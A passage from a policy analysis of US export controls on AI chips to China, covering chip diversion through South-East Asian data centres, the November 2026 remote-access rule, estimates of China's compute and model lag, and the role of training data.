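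Huang testified in public two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, telling Nvidia to preserve every document on the matter. Huang said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China, which could have been before or after his public denial that May. He also said he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time and could not answer for the companies that bought Nvidia chips from its customers. McGuire found the answers evasive and pointed out that the hearings had failed at their main task of finding out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies.

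Lawmakers are also questioning the government's handling of Megaspeed. Nvidia says that BIS never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to it. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, as some accounts say, they let the sales continue for a year or more. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025, and Meeks wants to know why the administration never told Nvidia of its concerns.

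### Why renting was legal

Even if every Megaspeed chip had stayed in Malaysia, Alibaba could still have used them remotely, which was generally lawful until November 2026. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. It reasoned that there is no export because nothing controlled leaves the country. The customer sends in data and gets results back, but never receives a chip, a copy of the software or any controlled technology.

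That was a sensible reading when the customer was renting a few processors to run a business program. It makes less sense for AI, where the result that comes back can be the weights of a new model. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. The rentals were legal even when the data centre was in the United States. (Other restrictions, such as those on military uses and on dealings with sanctioned companies, still applied.)

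There is a case for leaving chip rentals unrestricted. A provider can cut off a rental customer, whereas a chip shipped to Shanghai can't be recovered, and rental income goes to companies within reach of American law. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued for CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. The argument is strongest if the provider is trustworthy and someone monitors what the customer does. Megaspeed is a poor example of either condition.

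The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access the "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. It also warned that restricting cloud access would change the nature of the controls. Officials decide once whether to license a shipment, but to control rentals they would have to track who uses a machine, and how much, for as long as it runs.

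The House moved first, passing a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 that stalled in the Senate. The House has also passed a revised version, but BIS acted before the Senate did.

### The guidance of May 2026

Before it dealt with rentals, BIS had to clear up confusion about purchases. Since 17 November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the buyer was. The rule covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its parent.

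The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce that scheme, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) states that the requirement had never lapsed.

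BIS took a year to clarify this. Its guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". That avoided shutting down working data centres, but it also let companies that had bought chips during the confusion keep benefiting from them for the time being.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The licence requirement for chips going to data centres applies if the data centre gives companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the sum is:

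12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent out up to 757 H200s to such customers. The limit is much lower for newer chips such as the B300, which has a TPP of roughly 54,000. A data centre can rent out about 220 of those, or three large racks.

The allowance is small by the standards of frontier AI, but not trivial. A 70-billion-parameter model that 10,000 H100s could train in 18 days would take 757 H100s about eight months to train. The H800s DeepSeek used for its V3 model come to 2.7 times the allowance.

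Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Unlinked sites count separately, so a Chinese company could in principle rent 757 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training one large model but would work quite well for answering users' prompts. The rule is therefore likely to slow training more than it slows the use of trained models.

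The rule also removes an exemption that reexporters often rely on. Foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content usually fall outside US jurisdiction, but a controlled chip stays controlled even inside a foreign-made server. Chip sellers, foundries and data centres must also check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

BIS will review applications case by case, so a Malaysian company that wants to buy H200s and rent them to a Chinese company might get a licence. The Chinese company would still face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the chips itself for use in Malaysia. Perhaps BIS sees the Malaysian company as a safeguard.

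The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be hard to police because they run on the same accelerators as language models. A company renting chips could use them to rank videos one month and train a language model the next, and the chips' owner would have to detect the change. Large social media companies will presumably want to classify as much of their work as possible as recommendation.

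Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Their existing chips are already in place, so the threat is to cut off new ones. This should worry operators that plan to expand, but it will have little effect on those content with what they have.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control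 system. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain than that of the South-East Asian countries, which follows the Megaspeed, Aperia and OBON cases, because none of the large public cases ran through Brazil.

The same rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

### Objections and early effects

Industry lawyers have focused on uncertainty. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS uses the rule to make "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers in the past. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions will want to know whether the agency now thinks they broke the law. The firm also expects companies to use their comments, due by 19 January 2027, to press BIS on the threshold and on how it adds up linked sites.

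Others worry about the commercial cost. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but argue that badly designed ones would damage American interests. The obvious risk is that if Chinese companies can no longer rent Nvidia chips, they will put more money into Huawei's.

The five countries' complaint is unequal treatment. A Malaysian-owned cloud company now needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, while the supplier of an American competitor nearby only has to file reports. Partner governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it in 2025, and these five now have similar grounds for protest. Malaysia can add that it has tried to cooperate, since in July 2025 it began requiring its own permits for the export or transit of American AI chips. Singapore has prosecuted suspected diverters in its own courts.

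BIS would answer that diversion continued anyway. That is a fair point, but under a licence requirement, officials in Washington treat an honest company in Kuala Lumpur as a suspect until they have cleared it. Whether this is tolerable depends mostly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

Nvidia moved to limit Chinese companies' access to rented chips both before the BIS rule and immediately after it. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was making its cloud partners meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota is a share of chips, a partner with 10,000 H200s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times what the BIS rule allows without a licence. A week later, Nvidia was telling customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia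 warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

Nanos and colleagues relay a Korean report that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). All this is from the first two weeks, when companies would be likely to stop and wait for advice. Some of the business may come back once BIS starts issuing licences. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and keep running models abroad.

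### Who is supposed to catch the smugglers?

Sellers do most of the checking. They are supposed to know their customers and refuse suspicious sales, but they also profit from those sales. Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed suggests that a large order can win approval even when the customer has little money and no track record. CNAS adds that chip companies lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports. Inspecting the chips at delivery helps, but it only establishes where they were that day.

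Officials have few resources to oversee those who carry out the checks. According to the CNAS study, BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 and spent about $55 million of it on enforcing export controls. Just three reported smuggling cases likely made $140 million in profit. The White House asked for $313 million for BIS for 2026. CNAS also wants companies to notify BIS whenever controlled chips change hands, and wants Congress to reward whistleblowers with a share of the penalties. Insiders probably know far more about diversion than any inspector, so the reward seems worth trying.

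Penalties for illegally shipping chip technology to China have grown, with Fortune (2026) counting nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026. But $252 million of that was a single penalty against Applied Materials, which had sent $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods deters a large American company with a reputation and assets, but it does little to deter a shell company that can close the next day.

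Subsidiaries of a company on the Entity List used to be free to buy unless BIS listed them too. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That November, it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS extended the suspension, the rule applies again.

The rule matters less for advanced AI chips, because the 2023 requirement already covers any company with a Chinese parent, listed or not. It matters more for weaker chips and other goods that need a licence only when the buyer is on the list. The weak point of both rules is that the seller has to find out who really owns the customer. That has been the central question in the Megaspeed case for three years.

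### Chips that report where they are

CNAS recommends a technical check that doesn't depend on ownership records. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which answers with a signature from a secret key that only that chip holds. The server then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than this:

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

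If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Southern China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The test can't prove that a chip is in China. A slow answer may come from a chip in Shanghai or from one on a congested network in Johor, and a chip that never answers may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Still, if 86,000 of 136,000 chips reply promptly, an auditor knows to ask about the other 50,000.

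BIS could require such checks without a new law, as a condition of export licences. The November rule makes that more useful because far more of the trade with South-East Asia now needs a licence. Congress may require the checks anyway. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require companies to build location verification into exported AI chips and to report suspected diversion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that lawmakers cleared the bill for a full vote in March 2026, and the defence bill released on 8 December includes it.

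Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that backdoors or remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This argument is strong against a mechanism that can disable a chip, but much weaker against one that only answers a timed challenge. Any new channel into a data centre still needs careful design. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own location software, which customers could choose to install, so the company evidently thinks the risk is manageable.

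The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. Regular reports from every chip would show whoever collects them where a company's data centres are and roughly how much compute it has. A bank or a foreign ministry might not want an American agency to know that. Chinese regulators cited proposals for tracking when they summoned Nvidia over the H20's security in July 2025, and buyers in friendlier countries may have the same worry. To address this, an independent body could run the servers and tell BIS only which chips had failed the test.

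Location checks would not stop barred companies from renting chips. A chip in Malaysia responds just as quickly whether its user is a local hospital or Alibaba. To police remote access, BIS would still depend on what the data centre knows about its tenants and is willing to report.

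## Have the hardware controls slowed the countries they target?

Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on a guess about how China would have done with free access to American chips since 2022. Smuggling makes the effect harder to estimate. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, a strong Chinese model could mean that chips matter less than American officials think, or just that enough of them got through. Stockpiles also delay the effect, because a developer who bought chips legally in 2023 could still be training on them in 2026.

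China's six leading AI firms might have bought fewer chips even without export controls, because they earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But exporters applied for licences to send China 3.4 million accelerators, which suggests that Chinese customers could pay for far more than they had.

Chip counts are the most direct evidence, but they don't show what developers did with the hardware. Comparisons between models measure capability, which governments care about more, but capability also depends on talent, methods and distillation (training on another model's answers). Developers know which shortages hold them back, but their statements may be shaped by a wish to impress investors and officials. Econometric studies can isolate a rule's effect on particular companies, but the main ones have measured share prices,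 patents and trade rather than progress in AI.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. By its October 2026 count, 72% of their computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead assigns chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world's stock. Including them gives roughly 8%, fairly close to the customs estimate.

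MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the highest recent figure for China, 15%, compared with 75% for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters and warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. None of these estimates counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's total.

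By a rough estimate, the controls have left China's AI compute about nine months behind where it would have been. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a share like that, it would have about twice the compute it has now. World AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles in about nine months. The estimate is fragile because the revenue share included other countries and Chinese companies might not have matched the surge in American spending after 2023. But Epoch AI found that the Chinese ownership share had fallen over time, as one would expect if the controls were working.

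China's domestic clusters are small, too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The size of the largest cluster matters more than the national total for training a single frontier model.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

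Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from weeks to eight months, mostly because they are based on different tests.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had closed almost completely. Its main evidence was votes on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, or about 85% of votes. But voters mostly judge answers to everyday requests, and two models that both handle those well can still differ greatly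 on hard ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a method from school testing that gives more weight to difficulty. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On a private test of translating programs between languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private results deserve more weight. CAISI also chose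 its tests before it saw the scores, although it isn't a neutral party.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, renewed the debate over whether the controls have slowed China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model ended a US lead that many had estimated at six to twelve months, but noted that smuggled chips and distillation may have helped. Ryan Fedasiuk, now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the gap had shrunk to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

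The most useful analysis of K3, the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), measures how far it is behind the US frontier on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index, which is similar to CAISI's method.

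| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

All of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The lag can also be measured as the time China will take to reach the current frontier. On scaling01's projections, Chinese models would need 8 to 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. American progress had sped up, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in capability than before.

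The best estimate of the lag in general ability in mid-2026 seems to be four to eight months, but the lag can't be attributed to the controls on this evidence alone. The average in Epoch AI's data starts in 2023, after the first chip rules, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. The gap has also narrowed while the rules have tightened, which counts against promises of a growing lead. But following is easier than leading, and distillation has probably made it easier still, so the gap might have closed entirely without the controls.

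### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, an AI company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether good models still needed so many chips.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, a weaker model trained two years earlier, took about six times as many.

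The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gave the $5.576 million figure that made headlines. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this figure covered only the final run and not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase price of the chips, which would have been about $50 million if each chip cost as much as an H100. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation (many of them H20s) and had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

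R1 cost even less to train because DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3. The company reported in a September 2025 *Nature* article that this step cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. Including V3's training brings the total to nearly $5.9 million.

Opponents of the controls took DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as proof of failure, since a Chinese company had come close to the frontier with weakened chips and a small budget. Supporters replied that the H800, the chip used to train V3, was legal to sell to China until November 2023. They saw V3 as evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule, and as little evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a strong supporter of controls, argued at the time that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older, which was roughly what one would expect given falling training costs.

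DeepSeek has described compute as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. The report is more credible than Liang's remark because it admits a weakness in DeepSeek's own product, while Liang had some incentive to complain about the bans.

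DeepSeek showed that a good team can get near the frontier with about 2,000 chips, so export controls can't keep capable models out of China. But the company's statements suggest that it would have built better models with more chips.

### What the 2026 models ran on

V4's launch drew attention partly because the model can run on Huawei processors (Fortune, 2026), but running a model is much easier than training one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. In February 2026 a senior US official, whose government has an interest in the matter, alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips.

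DeepSeek's plans point to the same division of labour. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users, and has no current plans to train on them. Based on Huawei's announced specifications, the installation would match about 80,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 190,000 in memory bandwidth, a balance that suits answering users. Outlook Business reports that Huawei is short of components, so delivery could take a while.

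Moonshot is in a similar position. Bloomberg reported that the company trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, according to Now Finance's *月之暗面據報尋求更多輝達晶片訓練下一代模型*. Chen (2026) says in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that it wanted more Blackwells for a much larger successor. American critics accuse Moonshot of using export-controlled hardware. If they are right, Moonshot evaded the controls to build K3, and people are wrong to call the model proof that chips don't matter.

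Epoch AI attributes developers' preference for Nvidia to software as well as hardware. The programming tools for Chinese chips have many bugs and poor documentation, so developers train on Western chips when they can get them. Training on Chinese chips is possible but costs more.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The most direct reports of a slowdown are also the most recent. On 26 November 2026, Reuters described trouble at two leading Chinese developers in a story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

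Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule on overseas data centres could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

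Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

The timing helps a little to separate the two causes. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of Z.AI's first delay, though a chip shortage caused by older rules might. The second delay is a forecast about compute. But the causes are still hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A company that can't collect a stronger model's answers has to produce more training material with its own models, which takes chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the two restrictions as arriving together.

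Moonshot's estimate covers the worst case, but the rule leaves each data centre a small licence-free allowance, and BIS may license more. Reuters's sources may also have wanted to blame the controls for delays that had other causes. The release date of K3's successor will provide a partial test. K3 came out in July, so a six-month interval would put its successor in January 2027.

Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.AI launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

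### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

GLM-5.4 fits a common argument against the controls, that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. V3 is the clearest example. Because the H800 has slow links, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, which engineers with H100s would have had less reason to do.

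But the work on communication mostly made up for a handicap that the controls had created. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. And companies with plenty of chips can be just as frugal when they want to be. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek's V3.1 came out the same month and took 3.6 × 10²⁴. The two scored 139.6 and 138.5 on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. (OpenAI could probably use its larger models to teach the small one.)

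The chip shortage has probably sped up some useful engineering, but there is little sign that Chinese developers are better off for it, and how hard they are trying to get Nvidia's chips suggests they are not.

### Have the controls built up Chinese chipmakers?

Export restrictions can stimulate invention by the people they target. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses patent and trade data to study China's own limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It finds that innovation and exports rose outside China in the industries that relied most on those metals. By the same logic, American controls should push Chinese companies to invent substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

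Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, mainly because exports of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped. Geopolitechs reports the argument that this shift will become permanent once buyers trust local suppliers and programmers have learned Huawei's software.

Huawei's share is larger, but the total supply is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The rare-earth study doesn't apply well here, because foreign manufacturers looking for substitutes could still buy the machines they needed, and Chinese chipmakers can't. SemiAnalysis (2025) attributes SMIC's poor yields partly to export controls.

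It's also doubtful that the controls caused much of China's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, and in 2026 it held back H200 chips that Washington had approved for export. A government that turns down foreign chips to protect local ones would probably have supported Huawei without the controls. The controls made its campaign more urgent and brought it more willing customers, but they also slowed the hardest parts.

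*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) gives a fairly measured Chinese view from the state newspaper Global Times. The analysts it quotes expect Chinese chips to take over much of the work of running models, but one concedes that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

### What the controls have cost the United States

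American companies lost sales. The best study of the general effect is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls also cut ties with other Chinese customers, and didn't find replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their shares lost $130 billion in value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell.

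The study covers export controls of all kinds, mostly before the AI boom, and Nvidia's history since then has been very different. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, when the chip controls began, to $57 billion three years later. Its annual research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years. Nvidia might have grown even faster with free access to China, but for much of this time packaging and memory limited how many chips it could make, and other buyers were waiting. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines whether making H200s for China would take chips from American customers.

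American chip companies could in principle lose more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that a complete break with China would cost them $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by 24%. The estimate assumes they lose the whole Chinese market, including sales of ordinary chips that current rules don't restrict. The warning applies better to toolmakers, which depend far more on China than Nvidia does.

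China has also retaliated. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In December 2024, a day after BIS extended its controls to memory and more equipment, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that such a ban would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week because of a shortage of magnets. That October China announced much broader rules, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the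 United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries of companies on its export blacklist for a similar period.

The chip controls were only part of the reason China restricted rare earth exports. The April licences followed President Trump's tariffs, and China could have used its position in rare earths in any serious trade dispute. But the October measures came ten days after the US rule on subsidiaries, and Lutnick said in July 2025 that the return of H20 sales was part of a deal over magnets. Washington therefore gave up some of its export controls to get Chinese materials. This looks more harmful to the United States than Nvidia's lost sales, because it limits what Washington can restrict next.

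### Training, deployment and military use

The controls have probably slowed the training of frontier models in China, judging by the country's low share of compute, its continued reliance on Nvidia and DeepSeek's statements. The length of the delay is much less certain. Several months is plausible, but the years that some supporters hoped for are hard to reconcile with Kimi K3. Until investigators get the count of diverted chips that McGuire wants, nobody can tell how much of China's progress came from chips that the rules were meant to block.

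The controls' effect on deployment is harder to judge. Chinese developers do run short of chips. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions days after releasing K3 because demand had strained its computing power, and eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce* reports that Z.ai restricted sign-ups for an earlier model. American companies have also rationed access after popular launches, so neither case is strong evidence of the controls' effect.

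Chinese models have nevertheless spread widely. China's internet information centre estimated that more than 700 million people in the country had used generative AI by June 2026. Abroad, open weights let other companies supply the hardware. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits in the memory of ten H200s, so an American cloud company can run it without using any chips in China. In mid-July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). American firms such as Coinbase were using Chinese models to save money. DeepSeek's price for a million tokens of V4 output fell from $3.48 to $0.87 between May and July. The controls may limit how many users a Chinese company can serve from its own machines, but they have not stopped its models from competing.

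The evidence is weakest for a military slowdown. Cyber tests are the best public measure of a capability with direct military value. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind the best closed models in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 did worse than that gap suggests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it failed in all 41 attempts to run its own code on the target, while the best American models succeeded about 20 times.

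K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as a sign that it could break into small, poorly defended companies by itself. An army can download K3. Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The notices don't show how the military uses the models, but they show that it can get useful ones from civilian companies without training its own. For military work, then, the controls matter mostly where an operation needs thousands of agents at once or the best model.

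## How much of an AI system's ability comes from its data?

A developer needs training data as well as chips. The amount of data affects a model's general capability, and particular records determine whether it can do specific things, such as recognise a Russian air-defence launcher in drone footage. A government can hold back a rival by withholding data only if the data makes a large difference and the rival can't collect, buy or generate it.

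### Who holds the data, and who can replace it

The table runs from the data that is easiest to replace to the data that is hardest.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can a rival make its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who collects it | Yes, cheaply |
| Licensed text | Publishers, archives, online forums | Mostly, by using other text or copying without a licence |
| Expert demonstrations and feedback | AI developers and the labelling firms they hire | Yes, by paying experts |
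| Practice environments for agents | AI developers and specialist suppliers | Yes, with engineers and time |
| Industrial and robot data | Factories, carmakers, robot makers | Only if it has the machines |
| Biological data | Public databases, hospitals, laboratories | Common DNA sequences, yes; results of rare experiments, slowly |
| Military sensor and combat data | Armed forces | Only of what its own sensors encounter |

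The non-profit Common Crawl publishes free copies of billions of web pages, which developers anywhere can train on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, grows fourfold each year. The resulting shortage of new text affects American developers first because they have the most computing power, so it gives Washington no leverage over China.

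Some owners now charge for their text. In 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google train on its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year. The licence gives Google a legal right to use the posts and a convenient feed of them, but a foreign company that ignores the law can copy much of the same text from Reddit's website.

Small amounts of expert work can have a large effect. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank a model's attempts. After training on their work, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But any developer can hire experts, and China has many engineers, doctors and mathematicians. A developer can instead train on a stronger model's answers.

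Agents learn in practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic check of the result. A simple programming environment contains public software with a known bug and a test that passes only once the agent has fixed it. Realistic environments are expensive to build in bulk. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. But building them takes software and engineers' time, both of which Chinese developers have.

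Robot data comes from machines that move real objects, so whoever runs the most robots can collect the most. In 2023 Google DeepMind and its academic partners published over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, later published more than a million of its own. Chinese factories also install over half of the world's new industrial robots, so China may have more robot data to withhold than the United States.

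Records from chip factories are harder to match. A factory raises its yield by studying measurements from many process steps. Export controls bar ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to SMIC, so SMIC can't collect the measurements those machines would produce.

Much biological data is already public. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and deposited in an open database. Results of experiments on dangerous pathogens are much harder to replace, because few laboratories can safely do that work.

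### What a tenfold cut in text would do

Researchers usually judge pretraining by the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. It takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its conclusions:

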